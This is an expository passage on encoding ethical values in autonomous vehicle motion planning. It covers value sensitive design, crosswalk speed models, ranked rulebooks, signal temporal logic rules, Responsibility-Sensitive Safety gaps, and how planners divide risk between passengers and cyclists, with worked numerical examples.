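Engineers can write principles down as costs and constraints, but these don't help them find the right principles or check whether the finished car respects them. Value sensitive design is meant to do both. According to *About VSD*, the method's own website, it dates from the 1990s and considers indirect stakeholders, such as pedestrians, as well as direct ones.

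*Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (Umbrello and Yampolskiy, 2021) divides the method into three investigations. The conceptual one identifies stakeholders and values, the empirical one studies what people need and do, and the technical one examines what the technology can support. Designers repeat them until the results agree. To turn values into specifications, the paper uses a hierarchy by the philosopher van de Poel, in which each value leads to norms and each norm to design requirements. For instance, legality leads to the norm of yielding to people on a crosswalk, which leads to a requirement to stop before the crosswalk whenever someone is on it.

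In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) applied a modified version of value sensitive design to a crosswalk that a car cannot fully see. The problem is how fast the car should approach when a large parked vehicle may be hiding a pedestrian.

Thornton and colleagues name safety, legality and mobility as the values by which the public will probably judge an autonomous car. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, listing the people affected as the car's occupants, pedestrians and other traffic. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) adds policymakers and society at large, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently.

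Designers need empirical studies of how people cross the street. Kapania and colleagues define a gap as the car's distance from the crosswalk divided by its speed. Citing earlier studies, they report that pedestrians rarely step out when the gap is under 3 seconds and are very likely to when it is over 7. The law varies by state. Nine US states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk that has no traffic light or stop sign, while nineteen other states require them only to yield.

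**Technical specification.** Thornton and colleagues modelled the crosswalk as a POMDP, in which the software acts on a belief about what it cannot see. A preliminary simulation study, Thornton's *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), sets out such a model in detail:

- The state consists of the car's speed (up to 10 m/s), its position on a 60 m path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing.
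- The car observes how much of the road ahead its lidar cannot see and whether its detector has found a pedestrian. The software uses both to update its belief that somebody is crossing.
- The actions are eleven settings, from 0 to 100 percent of the desired speed.
- The reward is +100 for reaching the end of the path, −50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the car cannot see anyone crossing.

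The car is cautious because of its belief that a pedestrian may be crossing. Suppose this belief starts at 50 percent, and the parked vehicle blocks so much of the view that the detector would miss a crossing pedestrian 70 percent of the time. If the detector finds nobody, the belief falls only to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or 41 percent. Driving on then carries an expected penalty of about 21 points (41 percent of 50). These probabilities are invented, but they show why detecting nobody is weak evidence that a blocked crosswalk is empty.

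Thornton found the policy using dynamic programming, which works out the best total reward obtainable from every state. She simplified the calculation by assuming that the state would be fully observable after the car's next step, arguing that the car's actions do not gather information. That argument seems doubtful at a blind spot, where a careful driver creeps forward to see more.

Thornton compared the POMDP policy with an "oracle" that was always given the pedestrian's position and a baseline that slowed down in proportion to how much of its view was blocked. With a hidden pedestrian, the oracle yielded. The baseline slowed, sped up again as its view improved and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP policy slowed to about 2 m/s. At that speed the steering software planned only a short distance ahead, so it could not find a way round the parked vehicle, and the car got stuck behind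 it. Thornton judged the policy too conservative.

Thornton and colleagues then ran a speed controller of this kind in an experimental vehicle on a closed course. The controller set the car's acceleration in real time according to the estimated probability that a pedestrian was crossing. The test showed that a car can do the calculation while driving, but a closed course cannot show how the policy would work among people who behave unpredictably.

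Thornton's thesis presents two rounds of value sensitive design for the crosswalk. Kapania and colleagues then turned her specifications into stricter requirements: no collision at any gap that a pedestrian might accept, compliance with the crosswalk laws of all 50 states, little deviation from the speed of traffic, and normal braking of no more than 2 m/s². Their controller has four modes (drive, yield, brake hard and speed up). To compare it with their own version of Thornton's model, they simulated 750 crossings with each.

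Both controllers kept a safe distance. Thornton's sometimes braked more gently, but it also slowed for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass. Kapania and colleagues count this as lost efficiency because one of their requirements is that the car yield only after somebody starts to cross, though a pedestrian might see it as courtesy. Their rule gives priority to confident pedestrians who step out and leaves hesitant ones waiting, so a requirement listed under "efficiency" also determines who goes first.

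The speed-up mode involves a similar judgement. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car accelerates to clear the crosswalk. In the simulations it stayed at least 2 m to the side of the pedestrian, but every simulated pedestrian walked at a constant 1.2 m/s, and a real one might freeze or run when a car accelerates nearby. The six trials with a real car also used a virtual pedestrian. In one, the car braked at 5 m/s² and overshot its stopping point by nearly 2.5 m, which was acceptable only because the designers had left a 5 m margin.

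### Comfort and speed near a blind spot

A comfort limit can also determine how fast a car may go. To be able to stop within the road it can see, a car must satisfy

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) ≤ visible distance

With 15 m of visible road and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the highest speeds are as follows.

| Hardest braking the designers plan for | Highest speed |
|---|---|
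| 6 m/s² | 42 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 31 km/h |
| 2 m/s² (Kapania and colleagues' comfort limit) | 26 km/h |

A design team that wants to spare passengers braking harder than 3 m/s² must therefore set the car's speed 11 km/h lower than a team that accepts 6 m/s². This adds about 3 seconds per 100 m to the trip. It also protects pedestrians, because a car at 31 km/h that can still brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency needs only about 9 m to stop, which leaves 6 m to spare.

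The faster car could brake just as gently on most trips and brake hard only on the rare occasions when someone steps out. Its passengers would save time and seldom notice the difference, but pedestrians would lose the spare 6 m. If the engineers record only "maximum braking 6 m/s²", a reviewer may not realise that they chose shorter trips over that extra distance.

### A weight is a price

Engineers can convert any weight on delay into the number of seconds that count as much as one unit of harm. In the cyclist case, the scores with the illustrative figures are

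- waiting: 2 + 20*w*
- passing wide: 8 + 2*w*
- passing close: 13

Waiting and passing wide tie when *w* is one third. Because the risks are in millionths, one second then counts as much as a third of a millionth of a unit of harm, and a whole unit counts as much as 3 million seconds. Passing wide and passing close tie when *w* is 2.5, where a unit of harm counts as much as 400,000 seconds.

| Price of one unit of harm (illustrative) | What the car does |
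|---|---|
| More than 3 million seconds (35 days) | Waits |
| Between 400,000 and 3 million seconds | Passes wide |
| Less than 400,000 seconds (4.6 days) | Passes close |

If the greatest harm on the scale is a death, setting *w* to 1 makes a death equal to about 12 days of delay. Design reviewers might approve "*w* = 1" without comment, though few people would sign a document that stated this equivalence in words.

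The weight is meaningful only with the risk estimates. The invented risks are deliberately large to make the arithmetic easy. If they were a thousand times smaller, the car would start to pass wide at a weight of 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years, which is longer than most people live. The same manoeuvre would then look quite reasonable. A regulator that asks companies for their weights should therefore also ask for their risk estimates.

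Programming a car to accept even a small added risk to save time implies a price on a life, even if the company never writes one down. Some people will object to any such price, but using a constraint instead also implies a judgment about how much safety is worth. Under the 1.5 m clearance rule, no time saving can justify passing at 1.4 m, and increasing the clearance from 1.5 m to 2 m has no value unless the cost function also rewards it.

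### Difficulties of translation

Many principles contain terms that software cannot use as they stand. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, describes translating high-level values into system behaviour as an unsolved problem, and one of her essays lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification. The British draft's "disproportionate" risk is an obvious candidate. Even "in the crosswalk" needed a definition. Kapania and colleagues count pedestrians as in the crosswalk from the moment they start moving towards it, even if they are still on the pavement. The crosswalk's legal extent also varies by state, covering the whole width of the road in California but only the car's half in Louisiana.

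Some values have no common scale. Engineers can measure comfort in metres per second squared and delay in seconds, but trust and courtesy have no unit. A designer may leave such values out because they are hard to measure, which gives them a weight of zero. When two measurable values compete, deciding how much of one to give up for the other is a moral choice that can't be settled by measurement.

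Some principles also depend on facts that sensors don't provide. A planner that minimises injury would have to know how badly each person would be hurt, but Gerdes and Thornton point out that a laser scanner gives a much poorer picture than human eyes and that software sometimes misclassifies what it finds. They suggest avoiding collisions by broad category, such as pedestrian or vehicle, instead of estimating injuries. This approach would sometimes cause serious property damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise, but the car could carry it out.

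More information would not always help. Gerdes and Thornton cite the engineer Noah Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. This choice would minimise harm in that one crash but put riders at a disadvantage for wearing helmets.

Principles that everybody accepts can still conflict. Umbrello and Yampolskiy use the term "moral overload" for cases where stakeholders hold several values that lead to incompatible requirements. Designers can sometimes remove the conflict, for example with a sensor that detects objects further around a parked vehicle, so that the car can be both safer and faster. Otherwise they need to weight the values or rank them in a fixed order. Gerdes proposes that when one person breaks the rules and causes an emergency, the car should do all it can to avoid hitting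 that person without endangering anyone else. This principle would apply to a cyclist who swerves into the car's path, but not to a slow cyclist ahead who has done nothing wrong.

### A workshop with engineers

In 2016 the US road safety regulator asked AV companies to explain how they dealt with conflicts between values. Some manufacturers and engineering organisations answered that it was unclear how to do so, and a year later the regulator dropped the request. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) responded with a simplified form of value sensitive design that requires little knowledge of ethics.

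They tested it in a four-hour workshop at Stanford with 16 people from the AV industry, most of them engineers. Groups of three or four worked on a single problem, in which a car is driving at 25 mph, 100 feet from a crosswalk, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20 percent chance of stepping out. The groups had the California crosswalk law and charts of stopping distances and injuries.

First they discussed solutions without guidance. Then they listed stakeholders, chose three to five, and wrote down the goals and values of each. Next they described the tensions by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". They tried to resolve one tension by satisfying both values (as a pedestrian bridge would), partly satisfying each, or giving one up. Finally, they sketched and presented a solution.

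With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car can stop before the crosswalk by braking at about 2.3 m/s², slightly above Kapania and colleagues' comfort limit. If it waits one more second to see what the pedestrian does, it needs to brake at about 3.9 m/s². Waiting avoids unnecessary braking in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the harder braking jolts the passenger, and the pedestrian has less protection if the road is slippery or the car detects them late.

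With the framework, the groups produced much longer lists of stakeholders than before. In the closing interview, participants said they could use parts of the method at work. One valued the separate step for naming tensions, because the usual practice was to favour one group without saying so. Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, worked out requirements for a driverless family car and similarly found that attention to values helped them identify stakeholders and manage their conflicting interests.

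This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Millar and colleagues evaluated their own framework without a comparison group, and nobody independent judged whether the later designs were better than the earlier ones. A group that spends several more hours on a problem will probably produce a longer list with any method.

The participants' complaints may be more informative. They found it much easier to name stakeholders than to say what those stakeholders valued, and they wanted clearer examples of the difference between a compromise and a trade-off. They also had no logical way to decide which stakeholders to keep, and worried that their choices would reflect their own biases. Millar and colleagues had deliberately left this open so that groups would look beyond the obvious candidates. On a real project, however, if a team drops a stakeholder at this stage, the cost function may never include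 a term for them.

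## Writing values as ranked rules

A cost function needs numerical weights for trading off the values in it, such as harm and delay. People often find it easier to agree on which value comes first than on a number. A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a stated order of priority, and engineers can build a planner around one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

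### Rules as measures of violation

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that assigns a number to every possible outcome. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not only the AV's. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation.

The formula for scoring violations matters most when the car has to break the rule. A rule that assigns 1 to any speeding and 0 otherwise does not favor a small violation over a large one. Censi and colleagues prefer to count the seconds above the limit, or to multiply those seconds by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid a pedestrian still slows down as much as possible. This measure also does not take age or sex into account, as the German rules require.

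A rulebook does not completely forbid any outcome, so the planner can always choose the least bad trajectory, even where strict constraints would conflict.

### Putting the rules in order

Censi and colleagues define the order as a preorder, so two rules may share a rank and designers may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

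If the designers rank all the rules in a single line, the result is a lexicographic order. The planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one.

In one experiment, nuTonomy's planner had to get past a stationary vehicle under two versions of a rulebook. Both ranked getting past the vehicle first and keeping the path short last. When clearance outranked lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed.

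Designers can also refine an order by ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a new rule at the very bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses an earlier strict preference between two outcomes, although adding a rule higher up might. A government could therefore fix the top of the order and let manufacturers complete it. Censi and colleagues recommend roughly this because they think engineers should not set priorities about safety and liability.

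The nuTonomy rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. Covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take an estimated 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

### The cyclist case under different orders

Three rules are enough to show how much their order matters when the AV comes up behind the cyclist. The violations below follow from the illustrative figures in the first section.

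| Violation (illustrative) | Wait behind | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance: metres short of 1.5 m | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Solid line: 1 if the car crosses it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Progress: seconds of delay | 20 | 0 | 2 |

If clearance from the cyclist ranks first, the car can't make a close pass. If not crossing the solid line then ranks second and progress third, the car waits, even for 20 minutes. If progress ranks second and the line third, the car crosses the line to pass wide, even to save one second. If the line ranks first, progress second and clearance last, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist.

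The designers could also rank clearance first and leave the other two rules unranked. Waiting and passing wide would then be incomparable, and each manufacturer could choose between them. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful for details the designers do not care about. However, the choice may matter to the oncoming driver, who bears part of the risk of a wide pass.

None of these rules measures risk directly. If designers put "minimise total risk" at the top, the car would always wait, because waiting has the lowest total risk. It would even stay parked, since almost any trip adds some risk. Designers therefore need to set a tolerance, such as the earlier limit of 10 per million on the risk to any one person, which allows the wide pass but not the close one.

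### A traffic rule in temporal logic

To compute a violation, software needs a precise version of each rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote twelve ranked driving rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. With the names of its conditions shortened, their rule for following another vehicle is

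G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,10]( cutting in ∧ O[1,1] ¬cutting in ) ⇒ safe distance )

The symbols have these meanings:

- G ("globally") means that the statement in brackets must hold at every moment of the planned trajectory.
- ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true".
- O ("once") means that something was true at some moment in the past. The numbers give the period in time steps of 0.2 seconds, so O[0,10] covers the last two seconds and O[1,1] refers to exactly one step ago.
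- The words stand for conditions that the software checks for each other vehicle, using positions and speeds.

The inner bracket describes the moment a cut-in starts, when a vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so one step earlier. Under the full rule, the AV must always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last two seconds. Without this exception, the AV would break the rule as soon as another driver moved into the gap ahead, and it might brake hard to restore the distance.

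The notation also provides a measure of how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule, or how badly it breaks it. For lane keeping, the standard measure uses the largest deviation from the lane, so a car that overtakes and returns gets the same score as one that overtakes and stays out. Halder and colleagues added the duration of the violation, with a weight that sets how much duration counts relative to distance, so a single ranked rule can contain its own trade-off.

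### Exceptions, and words that resist coding

The Highway Code's exception for slow cyclists is in Rule 129, and it has three conditions: the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, crossing the line is necessary, and the road is clear. An engineer could write this part of the rule as

G( crossing the line ⇒ cyclist ahead ∧ cyclist at 10 mph or less ∧ road clear ∧ necessary )

The full rule would need alternatives for stationary vehicles, horses, road maintenance vehicles and turns into side roads or premises.

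With the exception in place, passing wide no longer violates the line rule. Under the order that made the car wait (clearance, line, progress), waiting and passing wide now tie on the first two rules. Passing wide does better on progress, so the car now passes, even though the engineers have not changed the ranking.

The speed condition is the easiest to code, but because a cyclist qualifies at 15 km/h and not at 17 km/h, a slight downhill slope or a small measurement error could cancel the permission halfway through the manoeuvre. Engineers could avoid this by checking the speed only when overtaking starts.

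"Clear" is harder because it depends on drivers who may not be visible yet. Suppose the AV passes at 36 km/h and must gain 25 metres on a cyclist riding at 15 km/h. This takes about 4.3 seconds, during which the AV travels 43 metres. An oncoming car at 60 mph covers another 115 metres in that time, so the AV needs about 160 metres of empty road. If the engineers allow for someone driving at 80 mph, it needs nearly 200 metres. They must decide how much speeding by other drivers to expect, and a more cautious assumption means the passenger waits longer.

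Whether overtaking is "necessary" depends on its purpose. A car that can stay behind the cyclist never needs to overtake to avoid a collision, so on that reading the exception would never apply. If the purpose is to arrive sooner, overtaking is always necessary and the word is redundant. A workable definition might count overtaking as necessary when the car cannot pass within its lane with 1.5 metres of clearance and its predicted wait exceeds some number of seconds, which the Highway Code does not give. "Safe" also needs a limit on risk before software can apply it.

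Halder and colleagues say that a formal rule removes the ambiguity of ordinary language, but it does so only because an engineer has already decided what "road clear" means. Two companies could use the same formula and define "road clear" with very different distances. A regulator should therefore ask for the definitions as well as the formula. Halder and colleagues also cite user studies that question how well people can interpret such formulas.

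A ranking can replace some exceptions. Halder and colleagues say it is often impractical to list every combination of conflicting rules, and give the example of letting a car use a bike lane to avoid a crash. If avoiding collisions outranks staying out of the bike lane, the car can do this without a special exception. But a ranking alone cannot let a car cross the line to pass a slow cyclist while forbidding it for a slow car, because the order of the progress and line rules is the same in both cases.

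### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The "safe distance" in the following rule also needs a definition. One well-known option is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. RSS uses explicit assumptions about how road users behave to define when a car has kept enough distance to avoid causing a crash. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the required gap is

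gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time t to respond and may accelerate at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car speeds up until it responds. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

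With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car, the result depends heavily on b₁:

| Assumed braking by the rear car | Calculation | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 | about 43 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 | about 24 m |

Choosing the parameter therefore means choosing which social values to favour. The 43-metre gap lets the AV brake fairly gently in an emergency, which helps its passengers and gives the driver behind more time to react. It also leaves room for other cars to cut in, which delays the AV each time. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap, a lane could carry about 1,500 cars an hour at 72 km/h. With a 24-metre gap it could carry about 2,500, but everyone would depend on cars being able to brake at 6 m/s², which may not be possible on a wet road.

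RSS also separates crashes that a car causes from crashes that others cause. Censi and colleagues express this with two rules, one for collisions that are the AV's fault and a lower-ranked one for collisions caused by others. They tested this ranking with an AV travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the AV to stop in time. When both kinds of collision counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the at-fault rule ranked higher, the AV stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

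Under the German commission's principles, people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it. This supports the second result, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But a strict order would also accept a fatal crash caused by somebody else to avoid a scratched bumper that was the AV's fault. A rule about serious injury should therefore rank above both rules about fault, even though this would sometimes increase the manufacturer's liability.

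### How planners compute a ranking

The direct way to find the best trajectory under a lexicographic order is to optimize for one rule at a time. The planner finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that achieve it, looks among those for the smallest violation of the next rule, and continues down the list. With twelve rules, it needs twelve rounds of calculation for each plan, and it replaces that plan a fraction of a second later.

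Halder and colleagues combined the rounds into one. They sort the violations of each rule into a limited number of levels and then calculate a single score. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle with three rules, ranked as collision avoidance, progress and lane keeping. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and lane violations 0 to 3. The score is

score = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane violation

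| Trajectory | Levels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes and stays out | 0, 1, 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1, 4, 0 | 48 |

These weights reproduce the ranking exactly. The worst lane violation adds 3 points, less than one level of progress. The worst results on both lower rules together add 27 points, less than one collision.

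The researchers tested the full set of twelve rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. The single-score method took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the cascade. The cascade also failed to find a solution in 51.3 percent of scenarios. Where both methods worked, their solutions were almost equally good. The simulated car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so even the single-score method was apparently too slow for real-time use on the researchers' workstation.

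The paper's two rule orders would lead an AV to respond differently to the cyclist. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, progress outranks lane keeping, so the car overtakes. In the set of twelve rules, lane keeping ranks sixth and keeping to the schedule ranks last. The rule about maintaining the flow of traffic does not apply behind a slow vehicle, so if the software classified the cyclist as a slow vehicle, the AV would stay behind.

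Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, developed a faster planner that only approximates a ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) groups nine families of rules into four weighted tiers: safety (100 million), regulation (100,000), comfort (100) and efficiency (1). The software replans ten times a second, and the typical calculation took 28 milliseconds. Without a time limit, the slowest took 5.7 seconds. A 90-millisecond limit cut that to 104 milliseconds, but the planner had to stop 11.9 percent of its calculations early and use the best plan it had found so far.

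In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the planner complied with sixteen safety and traffic rules 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a replay of the human driver. These percentages include moments when a rule did not apply, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages themselves. On the rule about passing distance to cyclists, the planner scored 98.9 percent and the human 99.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The planner also entered bike lanes slightly more often than the human did, a statistically significant difference. None of the nine rule families specifically covered passing distance to cyclists or entering bike lanes.

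Hajieghrary and colleagues then removed the ranking by giving all four tiers the same weight. The gap to the human driver on the sixteen rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When they raised every weight to 100 million, the gap was 1.03 points. The order of the weights therefore mattered more than their size, although the effect was modest and they tested it only in simulation.

Both planners look only three seconds ahead, so neither can directly compare a 20-second delay with a 2-second one or follow a 4.3-second overtaking manoeuvre to its end. Engineers have to supply an estimate of what happens later. If the estimated wait is too short, the car will seem more willing to wait than its rulebook was meant to make it.

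### When weights can replace a ranking

Weights let the planner solve only one problem, but they can produce a different choice from a strict ranking. In the cyclist case, the illustrative penalty of 20 for crossing the line kept the car waiting only if it expected a delay of less than 28 seconds, whereas a strict ranking would keep it waiting however long the delay. A higher penalty only raises this threshold, unless the delay has a maximum. The levels used by Halder and colleagues set one, because every delay above a certain length falls into the highest level.

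The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose the car gains 1 point for every metre of clearance it gives up and loses *w* points for every metre below 1.5 m. If *w* is greater than 1, the car keeps the full distance. If the penalty is instead *w* times the square of the shortfall, the car always gives up some clearance, however large *w* is, because the penalty for a very small shortfall is less than the gain. The best shortfall is 1/(2*w*) metres, which is 5 cm when *w* is 10 and 0.5 cm when *w* is 100.

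In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) prove more general versions of these results. Linear penalties can reproduce a strict ranking exactly if the problem is convex. Convexity requires, among other things, that a blend of any two possible trajectories is also possible. Avoiding a parked car is not convex, because the average of a path to its left and a path to its right goes through the car. Planners therefore often solve a convex approximation close to the current plan. Squared penalties, which the Torc planner used, cannot reproduce the ranking exactly with any finite weight when a rule prevents the car from gaining something it otherwise would.

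Even with linear penalties, the right weights change as the car moves. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated which weights would reproduce the ranking at different moments in 14 types of simulated driving situation. No single set of weights worked at all the sampled moments in any of them. Weights calculated for one moment were valid at another in 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode behind a slow vehicle, sampled every 0.1 seconds, the typical set had stopped working by the next sample, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The weights stopped working because the rules that restrict the car keep changing as traffic moves. This explanation is plausible for other episodes too, but only this one was measured in such detail.

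The results also cast doubt on the common practice of setting each tier's weight at ten times the next tier's. In nine of the eleven situations where suitable weights could be calculated, the central values were nearly equal across the tiers. In a separate check of two situations, comfort needed a weight of at least 89 to outweigh the car's other goals, but the usual scheme gave it 10.

One proposal is to use weights most of the time and switch to the full cascade when a monitor flags a possible mismatch between the weights and the ranking. In tests, the monitor detected only 55 percent of mismatches. A company that describes its weights as a strict ranking should therefore have to show how often the weights and the ranking lead to the same choice.

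### Strict priority or trade-offs

The best argument for strict priority is that small benefits cannot add up to justify a serious harm. If the rules are weighted instead, saving enough seconds will eventually justify passing a cyclist closely. Ranking clearance first prevents this, and a regulator can confirm it by reading the order of the rules. The designers also don't need to defend a number for how many seconds saved would offset a cyclist's injury.

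The main objection is that a strict ranking ignores how much is at stake on each rule. Halder and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.001 on a higher rule can outweigh a huge difference on all the lower ones. In the cyclist case, if clearance outranks not crossing the line, the car would cross into the opposite lane to increase its clearance from 1.49 to 1.50 metres. Levels solve this problem. If clearances from 1.40 to 1.50 metres count as equal, the car stays in its lane. But the designers have then decided to give up as much as 10 cm of the cyclist's space to avoid crossing the line. Levels can also reverse the original ranking of two trajectories, though Halder and colleagues found that finer levels reduced the resulting errors.

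Uncertainty makes the objection stronger. A rule assigns a violation to a known outcome, but a planner has only probabilities. If a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision counts as a violation, the collision rule will decide almost everything, and comfort and delay will hardly ever matter. If only a chance above some limit counts, the choice of limit largely determines how safety is traded against comfort and delay, as the choice of a weight would have.

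A rulebook can combine strict ranking with trade-offs. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and they used one to balance a late lane change near a junction against sharper turning. In the cyclist example, keeping the risk to any person within a set limit could rank first and clearance second, with the solid line and the delay merged into a weighted sum at the third rank.

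This arrangement seems better than either a single cost function or a complete ranking. It rules out a close pass however long the delay, but allows the car to cross the line after a long enough delay if the risk is low. Where the law allows no exception, for instance because the cyclist is riding faster than 10 mph, the line rule needs its own, higher rank, and the passenger has to wait.

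## Dividing risk between passengers and other people

A limit on the risk to any one person still allows many trajectories, and these divide the remaining risk differently. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of an AV driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist raises the risk to her, because she has no protection, while moving towards the truck raises the risk to the AV's passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the AV. The AV has to take some position between them, so its software divides the risk even if nobody has considered how it should.

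Geisslinger's dissertation extends a planner that he built with two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the original planner, which combines five principles: keep risk below a maximum, minimise total risk, treat people equally, protect whoever could be hurt worst, and consider who is responsible for the danger. The three researchers wanted to put the EU expert group's recommendations into working code, and they published that code.

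### How the planner works

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different positions across the road with different speeds. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
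3. It takes the best level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again.

To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely position at every moment, with a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. The planner adds up the part of this spread that the AV's body would cover. An AV that would hit a cyclist after 1 second would probably still overlap her position after 1.1 seconds, so adding the risks at every moment would count the same crash many times. The planner therefore uses the highest value:

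risk of a trajectory = highest value of (collision probability × harm) at any moment

The planner accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will go. It assumes that the sensors have found everyone and identified them correctly, which the Uber test vehicle in Tempe failed to do.

### Estimating harm

The harm model has two formulas. The first gives the change in velocity of road user A in a collision with road user B:

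Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The second formula converts the change in velocity into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the three c values from US crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. The value of c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

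Suppose a 1,500 kg AV travelling at 36 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with her bike. Her velocity changes by about 20 km/h and the AV's by about 1 km/h. If the AV instead hits an equally heavy car coming the other way at 60 mph (97 km/h), both vehicles change velocity by about 66 km/h. Passing the cyclist wide could therefore lead to the worst crash, though that crash is unlikely.

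The model contains at least two value judgements. One is in H, the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues defined harm this way because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, their planner treats a crash that would probably break someone's leg badly the same as one that would probably kill them.

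The researchers' other judgement was to treat collisions on either side of a car as equally harmful. In the crash records, collisions on the driver's side did more harm than those on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner that used these figures directly would learn to hit other cars on the passenger's side. Treating the sides equally protects front-seat passengers but probably allows slightly more injuries overall.

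### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner may choose a trajectory above the maximum acceptable risk only if no better one is available. Geisslinger tested this limit on a simulated rural road with a slow scooter ahead and oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtook because the planner heavily penalized slow driving. With a limit of 0.1 per million, the car stayed behind the scooter, although the planner had no explicit rule about overtaking.

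This requires planning far enough ahead. Geisslinger found that a one-second plan was too short to assess the danger of overtaking. Even two seconds may be too short for the cyclist case, in which overtaking takes 4.3 seconds by an earlier calculation.

A limit of 0.1 per million would exclude every option in the cyclist case, since even waiting carries a risk of 1 per million (an invented figure) to the passenger and to the cyclist. When no trajectory meets the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises only the risk costs, so the car would wait, however long the delay.

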